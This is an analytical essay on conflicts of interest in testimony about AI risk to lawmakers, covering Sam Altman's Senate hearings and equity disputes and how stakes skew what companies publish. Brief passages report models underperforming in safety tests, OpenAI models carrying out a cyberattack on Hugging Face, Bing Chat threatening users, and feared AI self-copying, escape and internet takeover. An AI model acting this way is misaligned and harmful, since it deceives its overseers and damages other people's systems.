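# Conflicts of interest in AI developers' and researchers' risk testimony to policymakers

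## What a conflict of interest is, and why lawmakers depend on interested witnesses

Risk testimony is any statement about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) made to inform policymakers. It includes sworn evidence to a legislative committee, written comments on a draft rule, private briefings and open letters to governments. Many of the people who give it work for AI companies, invest in them, compete with them, study them on grants or campaign against them. They therefore have a stake, which is what they gain or lose if lawmakers believe them. Some stakes favour alarm (claiming that the risk is higher than the listener thinks) and others favour reassurance (claiming that it is lower). The most important companies here are the developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Their executives and staff stand to gain or lose large sums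 from AI policy, and they also know more than anyone else about the systems that lawmakers ask about.

### The definition

The idea of a conflict of interest began in the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who are legally required to act for someone else, and medicine took it up in earnest in the 1980s. Under the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, a person has a conflict of interest when her situation carries a risk that some secondary interest will unduly influence her professional judgement about a primary one. Later medical writers tend to quote this definition from the report, whose committee drew on work by the ethicist Dennis Thompson.

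The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for a researcher it is the integrity of the research. Secondary interests are the other things the person wants, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. Most of these are legitimate, and the committee objected to them only when they outweighed the primary interest in a professional decision.

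The definition applies to risk testimony, but imperfectly. A doctor owes a duty to the patient, whereas a chief executive testifying before a committee owes her legal loyalty to her company. Still, when she gives an expert judgement on how dangerous a technology is, lawmakers rely on it much as patients rely on a diagnosis, and the primary interest is then an accurate account of the risk. The subject is harder here than in medicine partly because the same witness may shift from expert to advocate within a single answer.

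The definition requires only a risk of undue influence, so a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone. Pointing one out is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it, and a witness does not refute it by saying that money would never sway her. The committee gave two reasons for not investigating motives: outsiders usually cannot establish them, and a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. It also considered the objection that people should judge a decision itself and not the finances of whoever made it. It answered that the people affected by a decision often cannot judge it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. That answer applies with some force to AI, since a legislator who hears that next year's model could help someone build a weapon has no way to test the claim.

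Whether someone has a conflict also depends on the task. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon with shares in a hip-implant company, who has a conflict when she writes a guideline on hip disease but not when she reviews a paper on foot ulcers.

A conflict of interest is different from bias, lying and error, though people often confuse them. Bias means that something has actually distorted a person's judgement, as when a researcher who owns shares in a drug company unknowingly reads a doubtful measurement as a good result. The Online Ethics Center warns in *Topics: Conflicts of Interest* that such unintended bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because the biased person is unaware of it. Lying requires intent. The Australian obstetrician William McBride lost his medical licence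 for falsifying data to show that the drug Debendox caused birth defects. He was apparently convinced that it did, so a person can lie about the evidence for a danger they sincerely believe in. Honest error requires neither a stake in the outcome nor an intent to deceive. A developer's safety team might test a model properly and tell a committee that it lacks some dangerous skill, but be wrong because the model performed below its real ability in the test. Researchers have seen this happen in experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

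### Money, career and belief

A stake can be financial (salary, shares, grants, contracts), career-related (promotion, reputation, future jobs) or ideological (a moral or political commitment that the claim would support).

Financial stakes are the easiest conflicts of interest to see, and speakers sometimes disclose them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from the US policy institute RAND, discloses that three of its authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and audits to AI laboratories and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and hold equity in it. The paper's recommendations include audit protocols for AI companies and wider security standards. The disclosure acknowledges that these measures could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular researchers helped design the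 study's methods. The company could therefore profit from alarm about AI security. This does not make the recommendations wrong, but disclosing it lets readers take it into account.

People disagree about whether careers and beliefs can count as conflicts of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) opens with a Scottish lawsuit that a lifelong smoker brought against Imperial Tobacco. The judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy reject this kind of reasoning and offer three tests for a true conflict. First, it must be possible, at least in theory, to get rid of the interest. An investigator can sell shares but cannot give up her training. Second, the interest must create bias in a consistent direction,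 as sponsorship does when it favours the sponsor. Third, its influence can spread well beyond one person, as when tobacco money distorted a whole literature on second-hand smoke. They argue that ambition fails the second test because a scientist can become famous on either side of a controversy.

They also point to a practical harm. In an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, every case where experts stepped aside over "intellectual" conflicts ended in a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had stepped aside for supporting a product.

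The law professor Marc Rodwin reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (2018), a printed debate with Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth. Rodwin argues that the law has never treated everything that biases people as a conflict of interest, and that stretching the term would make it "merely another phrase for bias". He adds that colleagues can see a scholar's commitments in her publications and attack them there, but often don't know about her finances.

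By contrast, *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2017) argues that there is no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial interests. People change their behaviour to gain status or avoid disapproval as readily as they do for money. Non-financial interests can also have wide effects in a consistent direction. In the United States, for example, the religious views of legislators and scientists on the embryo led to limits on public funding for stem-cell research. Even if beliefs did need to be handled differently, that would not make them a different kind of interest. In practice, the two kinds are also entangled. Drug companies court influential doctors with both fees and recognition, and a promotion brings both pay and standing.

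Most medical articles on the subject agree with Wiersma and her co-authors that non-financial interests can be conflicts of interest. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that 198 of 206 articles treated them as conflicts. However, this is a count of opinions, since nearly half of the articles were editorials, letters and similar pieces, and only six discussed actual instances. There is much more evidence that financial interests are associated with favourable results than that careers or beliefs are. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues describe the evidence on careers and beliefs as a small number of observational studies that other researchers have rarely replicated. Part of the difference may be that people have looked more at financial interests. In one set of 200 clinical trials that the same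 researchers cite, 57% disclosed a financial interest and 4% a non-financial one.

The two sides are to some extent answering different questions. Bero and Grundy's tests suit an institution that must decide whom to exclude. A legislator hearing one witness has the narrower question of whether this person would have said the same thing whatever the evidence. It hardly matters to her that beliefs in general can bias people in either direction, because she can usually find out which way this witness leans. Someone who has campaigned for years to halt AI development will predictably call the risk high, and an investor who has written essays against regulation will predictably call it low. Career and ideological stakes therefore bear on how much weight testimony deserves, even where they are poor grounds for excluding anyone.

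A belief may result from studying the evidence, which supports Bero and Grundy's position. If a researcher thinks AI is dangerous because she has spent ten years studying the question, discounting her testimony for that view penalises her for her expertise.

### Which way a stake pulls

Whether a witness stands to gain or lose from a claim depends on what lawmakers are likely to do about it. Suppose a committee is considering two bills. One would require every developer to pay for a yearly safety audit, and the other would stop everyone from training larger models. A shareholder in a big developer may gain from the audit bill, if the company can absorb a cost that strains its smaller rivals, but will probably lose from the halt. The statement "these models could cause a catastrophe" could therefore help or hurt her, depending on which bill it leads to. A firm that sells audits is in much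 the same position, since it profits when clients are worried but needs them to stay in business.

One person can also hold different kinds of stakes that favor opposite policies. An employee of an AI developer may have shares that give her a financial reason to want fewer restrictions and a sincere fear of AI that leads her to want more. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, reports that companies in the industry also want different and sometimes opposite rules. A lawmaker who knows only that a witness works for an AI company therefore cannot tell whether to adjust her claim up or down.

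### Why lawmakers cannot send interested witnesses away

A judge with shares in one of the parties steps aside, and another judge takes the case. Lawmakers who want to understand an AI model often have no such substitute, because the developer holds the evidence. Developers know what data they trained the model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this information stays undisclosed. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, including security. Leading companies also run internal models that are more capable than any available to the public. An outsider can't simply build a copy to study, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the trend since 2020 continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

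*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes the same imbalance in lawsuits. It lists seven things that developers have and their opponents lack, including the model, the data, usage logs, and the computing power to analyse them.

Whoever holds the evidence also chooses which parts to show. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that a technology company can publish true, favourable findings and withhold the others without committing fraud. They cite four Meta employees who gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors. Without the leaked documents, Congress would have had little basis for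 questioning the company about this research.

Expertise is also hard to separate from interest. Bauer and colleagues note that in medicine the people with the fewest non-financial interests tend to know the least about the subject. In AI the problem includes financial interests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many experts on the most advanced systems hold equity in the companies that build them, and that excluding all of these experts from audits could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, they propose that a lead auditor own no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else involved disclose what they own. Some of these authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they too have a stake in the growth of auditing.

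Outside reviews can narrow the gap somewhat. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one section of a risk report by Anthropic, on the danger that AI might speed up AI research itself. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It found that a staff survey used in the report offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. A legislator could have spotted some of these problems from the public text. But METR also saw five passages that the public version omits and a nonpublic supplement with some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*.

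METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in this pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Such work depends on the companies' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use nonpublic information, and that an auditor may fear losing future access if the findings are unwelcome. New transparency laws may reduce this dependence, but it is too early to know by how much.

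Lawmakers therefore have to listen to the industry, which creates a risk of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. It can mean rules that are too weak, or rules that are too strict if they protect established firms from newcomers. Industry influence that leads to good policy does not count as capture.

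A regulator who ignored every interested witness would lose much of what is known about AI systems. She can't believe them all either, because some of their claims contradict each other. She has to decide how much a claim should change her view, given that the witness might have made it whether or not it was true.

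## What AI company leaders have told lawmakers since 2023, and what they stood to gain

### The licensing proposal of May 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate his industry. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he wanted a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass set safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the threat of being put out of business would give developers a reason to behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should have the power to do that.

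Altman was less forthcoming about the danger itself. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then asked for his biggest nightmare, suggesting that it might be job losses. Altman talked about jobs and described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear. In his opening statement, Altman had told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks", but that governments would need to step in as models became more powerful. Reassuring lawmakers about current products while warning them about future ones is convenient for a company with something to sell, though someone who sincerely believed that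 the danger grows with capability would say the same thing.

OpenAI had a stake in the licensing proposal. It already had one of the most capable models and the staff to test it, so it could probably have obtained a licence more easily than a newcomer. Altman partly anticipated this objection by asking that new laws leave room for smaller companies and open-source models. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in who would run its regulator. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman if he would be qualified to run the new regime, Altman said he loved his current job but that OpenAI would happily recommend qualified people.

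The other company witness, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, disagreed with him. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to leave the underlying technology alone. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies, backed both the agency and a safety review like the one for new drugs. OpenAI and IBM gave opposite answers to the same question within minutes, so senators at this hearing had no single industry view to discount.

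### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Kennedy also asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no: "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." The answer probably helped his credibility, because it suggested that, unlike most chief executives, he would not gain or lose money from how Congress treated his company.

The part of Altman's answer about equity was true of shares he held directly. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) still reported no direct holding three years later. But it left out an indirect interest. Altman owned part of Y Combinator, a firm he used to run that funds and advises start-ups, and Y Combinator owned part of OpenAI. In a December 2023 piece quoted by Gruber (2026), Marcus wrote that Altman's answer had been "only half the truth" and that he should have disclosed the rest. Altman confirmed the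 Y Combinator interest in a federal court in California on 12 May 2026, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported.

Altman had a second indirect stake in OpenAI, through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Altman disclosed this stake himself and said he had sold it. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*, an anonymous repost and so a weak source, adds that OpenAI's website acknowledged his Y Combinator interest but that the Sequoia stake had not been public. Neither account dates the sale, so it is unclear whether Altman still had the Sequoia stake when he answered Kennedy. The size of his remaining interest through Y Combinator is also uncertain. News Minimalist's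 summary describes it as negligible, but Marcus thought it might be worth tens of millions of dollars.

Whether the answer misled the Senate is disputed. Altman was in court because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival developer xAI, had sued him and the company. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged the truthfulness of the 2023 testimony because it left out the indirect interest, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman's lawyers complained afterwards that the cross-examination had been "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", as Tech Brew reported. Musk also had a large stake in the case, since he was asking for $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal. But Altman himself admitted the indirect interest. It remains open whether a brief reply about pay should have included it. A senator hearing "no equity" would most likely have wrongly concluded that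 Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI's success.

Altman's investments in other companies may matter more. The trial produced a list of his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025. Reuters reported that the largest was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion power plant. He also held $633 million in the financial software company Stripe. Some of the other holdings were much smaller. His stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was worth $3.2 million.

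Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, and he testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with it, some months before he told Kennedy in 2023 that he had "no equity in OpenAI". Helion signed an agreement to supply OpenAI with energy in 2024. Altman could therefore profit from OpenAI's growth without owning any of OpenAI, if its spending raised the value of companies he did own. Nobody on the subcommittee asked about this, and his answer about equity did not address it. Altman's defence is that he disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside where appropriate. He told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" in the Helion deal and did not sign it. But recusal from one contract does not stop him from benefiting when OpenAI needs more electricity.

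On 8 May 2026, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest involving these investments. The committee wanted to know whether executives use nonprofit money to inflate the value of start-ups in which they have a stake. It asked OpenAI for a briefing from its lawyers and for documents going back to 2015, including its conflict-of-interest policies, by 22 May. Comer cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have increased Helion's value more than sixfold. He also cited a report that OpenAI's earlier board had asked Altman to step down partly because it knew so little about his investments.

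The letter requests information and makes no finding against Altman. It takes most of its facts from news coverage. It does not mention his 2023 Senate testimony, so it is not evidence that the House thinks he misled the Senate. Days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public.

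### July 2023, and the hearings as a whole

Two months after Altman's appearance, the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks, and recommended a testing and auditing regime for new models. As the co-founder of a company that sells such models, he had a direct financial stake in how Congress responded.

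Bengio and Russell were at least as worried, and neither ran a company like Anthropic, so a developer's financial stake cannot fully explain the alarm at this hearing. Both had signed an open letter that spring calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The two researchers did have a stake of another kind in their public positions, but they had acquired it by arguing for the view they now put to the Senate. The proposed remedies differed more than the warnings did. The pause would have stopped Anthropic's main line of work, whereas the company could continue that work under tests and audits. If a stake distorts testimony from a company that admits the danger, the distortion may be easier to find in the company's policy requests than in its description of the risk.

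Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

These were the first two of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach studied all six, a total of 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then went through the hearings statement by statement, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes, to find the ideas about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated.

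Leach found three ideas in the hearings. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman spoke of tools that might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, while admitting that current systems could not. Leach observes that senators often dropped such qualifications when they repeated the claims. The second is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, told the subcommittee that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", an image Senator Cory Booker had used at an earlier hearing. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that carries American values, so restricting them would help China. She argues that together these ideas made strong regulation look pointless or unpatriotic, and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and pollution.

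Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her figures do not quite support this. In the text she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but elsewhere she counts 21 witnesses and lists 21 in the appendix, and no definition of industry gives ten of sixteen. Eight of the 21 (38%) are labelled only "Tech Industry". Adding those with a mixed label, such as Marcus and Bengio, makes eleven (52%). Adding people who had left the industry makes thirteen (62%), including William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who came to the final hearing to speak as an insider.

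The label also covers companies with very different stakes. Three of the eight pure industry witnesses ran small firms that make or detect synthetic media, and they testified at the hearing on election deepfakes. A company that sells deepfake detection gains from alarm about deepfakes, while Nvidia gains when developers buy more chips. Witnesses from outside the technology industry had interests too. Media trade associations and the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast testified on the future of journalism, and publishers want AI companies to pay for their articles.

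The three themes are one author's reading. Leach coded the material alone, so it is unknown whether another reader would have marked the same passages. She quotes representative examples but doesn't count how often each idea came up or compare industry witnesses with the rest. One of her clearest examples of talk about enormous benefits, the estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, comes from Russell, an academic who wanted a pause. It is also hard to tell from such quotations whether senators got these ideas from the witnesses or already held them. Leach's own views are clear from her paper, which treats "AI" as a marketing term and the industry's promises as hype.

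At least one exchange in the transcript fits badly with her claim that Altman and Blumenthal were unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the power of the companies doing it. Altman agreed at the first hearing that an agency should be able to revoke a developer's licence. He may not have meant it, or may have expected that no agency would ever revoke one, but he did endorse a limit on companies' power on the record.

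### The reversal of May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he said requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. He asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set technical standards for AI. The executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He was the least willing of the four to accept oversight, though in 2023 he had been more willing than the other company witness.

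Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), does not propose a licence or an agency. In it, Altman predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields, will arrive while President Trump is in office. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Altman conceded that AGI would "create new risk areas", but expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". Much of the rest of the statement is about the chips, energy and data centres that OpenAI needed.

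By then the company had more to lose from delay. ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Fortune (2024) had reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman a 7% stake, possibly worth over $10 billion, as it restructured into a for-profit company. He told employees there were no plans for a "giant equity stake" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He was also still on Helion's board. In his opening remarks, he said the next decade would be about "abundant intelligence and abundant energy" and mentioned Helion as a company he had got to work on, but did not say how much of it he owned.

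Observers have offered several explanations for the change, one of them political. In 2023 a Democrat chaired the hearing and Joe Biden was president. In 2025 the chair was Ted Cruz, who opened by attacking European-style rules, and removing barriers to AI was a White House priority. The blogger thezvi, a critic of OpenAI's new position, called it a "pivot to jingoism" in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and complained that Altman acted as if AI had no major downsides. That complaint is slightly overstated, since the written statement included a line about new risk areas, but Altman did say far less about danger than before.

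A commercial explanation fits the same facts. Licensing is attractive to a company that expects to receive one of the few licences, but much less so to one that has a product to update every few months and investors waiting for a return. Altman could also have changed his mind, since two years of releasing models to hundreds of millions of people without a catastrophe might reasonably make someone less afraid of the next model. But he also told the senators that AGI was close, which should make oversight more urgent unless he had learned something reassuring about how to control it. In his written statement, he said little about this except that OpenAI tests its models "relentlessly" by trying to make them misbehave.

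Some of the difference may come from the questions lawmakers asked. In 2023 they mainly wanted to talk about safety and regulation, while the 2025 hearing was about how to outmanoeuvre China (Fortune, 2025). Leach's third theme was already present in the earlier hearings, so the argument from competition was available to Altman in 2023, but he used it much more once the committee had made competition the subject.

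### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Altman kept roughly the same position as in 2025. In Washington in early June, he urged Congress to reject proposals to require federal approval before a model's release, according to people familiar with his message. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reports that he asked instead for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and for government scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Under Altman's proposal, the government could find out that a model was dangerous but could not block its release. Scripps News reported in *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) that OpenAI filed preliminary papers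 to go public the same month. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to oppose a rule that could delay its next product.

In July, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman met lawmakers afterwards and acknowledged that other systems might have been affected. Kanchwala writes in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* that Altman favours "pacing" AI development, as distinct from slowing it.

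The warnings then grew much stronger. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Altman agreed in a social media post that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Musk also called for more government oversight. These were public statements, not sworn evidence, but they were plainly meant to influence the government. The three men were not necessarily asking for the same thing. Altman's post asked Washington for help with international coordination, which is very different from the domestic licensing agency of 2023.

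This episode counts against the idea that Altman's earlier reversal was purely political, because he was now publicly disagreeing with the president whose arrival was supposed to explain that reversal. The episode fits better with a change of belief after a frightening event. But calling for the whole industry to pace itself could also have helped OpenAI by shifting attention from its own conduct to the industry's. OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the company about it the week before.

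The financial incentives here are mixed. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because a slower build-out could reduce demand for chips and construction materials. The warnings therefore hurt some AI investors, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to such investors. But the likely losers in that account were suppliers, not the three men's own companies, and a slowdown that applied to every developer would not make any of them fall behind the others.

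Trump answered the same Monday. He called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX", and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said only China was happy about. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump also had a stake, because he had opposed AI regulation since returning to office and his party faced midterm elections in November. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told him by phone during a podcast interview that he also thought there was too much alarmism. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

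President Trump mocked the executives' business sense by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That argument weakens his charge of a hoax. If the regulation really would ruin their companies, the executives were speaking against their own interest, which people usually take as a reason to believe a witness. To sustain the charge, Trump would need to explain what the executives gained from a hoax, and his posts did not.

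Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more careful criticism in an interview published on 3 October. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that he did not deny the danger and held the laboratories responsible for managing it. When the interviewer raised the executives' calls for regulation, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." The challenge is fair, since a company is free to follow its own advice. The usual reply is that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals without removing the risk, so its failure to stop does not prove it insincere. Bessent seems to accept the same logic for countries, because he said in the same interview that the United States could not lose its lead to the Chinese.

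Congress did little in the days after the warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, while Democrats met privately to discuss AI and pressed for a stronger response, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the reporters that lawmakers "never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

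## How a stake changes what people say about risk

Altman's testimony changed between 2023 and 2025, and so did OpenAI's interests, but the transcripts can't show whether one caused the other. A stake can change what lawmakers hear without anyone lying, in ways that each leave different evidence or none. It can affect who works at a company, how those people interpret ambiguous results, which results they publish and what they are free to say once they leave.

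### Who takes the job

Selection can skew what a developer's staff say about risk without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half the researchers considering jobs at an AI developer think the technology is very dangerous and the other half think the danger is small. If the second group is three times as likely to accept, three-quarters of the new staff will sincerely say the danger is small. Resignations can widen the gap if people leave when they become worried. Selection can also raise the share of worried staff, since a developer known for its concern about safety may attract people who were already frightened of AI.

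Opinions about risk affect who joins an AI developer and who stays, so the staff's opinions, even when honest, are an unrepresentative sample of those in the field. Checking whether a particular witness is sincere won't detect this. An investigator would need to know what the staff believed before they joined, and what the people who left or turned the job down believe.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same process in research funding and call it "industrial selection". A company finds scientists whose methods or topics already suit it and funds their work without interfering in it. The money helps their careers, and some become editors and reviewers who judge other scientists' papers. Drug companies, for example, supported researchers whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs, which treat irregular heartbeats, were safe and effective.

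Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election had a similar filter, which the project's outside observer called "independence by permission". The two academics who led the project already had ties to Meta, and they could recruit only people who had worked with the company on an earlier project. Every experimental design also needed Meta's approval.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is one source of unintended bias. A person who hopes ambiguous evidence will turn out well demands more proof of bad news than of good news. Comparing how the same organisation handled welcome and unwelcome findings can reveal this bias.

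Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer a possible example. When Meta's researchers studied whether its platform improved well-being, they accepted a benefit as statistically significant at a threshold of 0.1, which chance alone would meet about one time in ten. The election studies, which might have revealed harm, used a stricter method that corrected for the number of outcomes examined. One of these studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who stopped using the platform. The result met the usual threshold of 0.05 before the correction (0.015) but not after it (0.076), so the researchers treated it as not significant. The corrected result would still have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being research.

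The correction was good practice, because anyone who examines many outcomes will find some flukes. The two sets of studies also had different authors, and outside academics worked on the election studies. The double standard may therefore reflect different research teams' habits rather than a preference for good news.

### Deliberate strategy

A speaker who is being deliberately strategic believes one thing and chooses what to say for its effect. Internal records are usually the only reliable way to detect this. In the late 1970s, the oil company Exxon made very accurate predictions of global warming and chose not to disclose them. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that their product damaged workers' lungs, and they also kept this quiet.

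Companies can also draw attention away from a product's risks using only true statements. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are harmful, but the research drew attention away from soft drinks and cigarettes. A company can even avoid collecting evidence of harm in the first place. The four Meta employees who gave documents to Congress alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children using virtual reality. If so, Meta's files would contain less evidence of harm because nobody had collected it.

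Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries facing regulation have often tried to delay it by calling for more evidence. They print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess which is about AI and which come from debates over tobacco and climate change. The quotations sound alike, but an honest sceptic would also ask for more evidence, so the resemblance is weak evidence of any particular speaker's motives. Likewise, someone who warns of catastrophe may be sincere even if the same words would suit a company seeking favourable rules.

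### Choosing which results to publish

Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its model can help someone make a weapon, and three show that it can. If the developer publishes only the other seven, a legislator who reads them will think the model is safe. This can happen even if every test team was careful and honest, because the distortion comes from choosing which results to publish.

Outsiders can detect selective publication only if they know which studies a company started. In 2020 Facebook banned several important accounts at once to reduce hate speech, and its employees later published a paper reporting a substantial drop. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that hate speech was rising and falling on every platform at the time, so the drop might have happened anyway. They also don't know of any published Facebook research on measures that failed. They suspect the company had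 tried other measures, but have no way to check. Medicine addresses this problem with public registries, where researchers record a clinical trial before it begins. Journals that publish research on technology do not usually require registration.

The choice of what to measure can have a similar effect. Twitter tested whether fact-checking notes written by its users slowed the spread of misleading posts and found that they did. However, it counted only the sharing that happened after a note appeared, when most of the sharing was already over. The notes would have looked much less useful if Twitter had measured total sharing.

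Registering a study in advance doesn't entirely remove the problem. Meta presented the advance registration of the 2020 election studies as assurance that it had hidden no results. It later emerged that, during the study period, the company had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on Facebook. The researchers were therefore studying an atypical version of the platform, and the journal's reviewers did not know.

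AI companies have similar discretion. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, threatened some users. Casper and colleagues report that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of their causes.

### Silence bought by contract

A contract can stop a willing witness from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the share-based pay they had already earned. For many of them this was probably worth millions of dollars.

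In a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision for doing so should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. His reply answers the charge that the company punished people, but a threat to take away someone's savings can keep them quiet even if it is never carried out.

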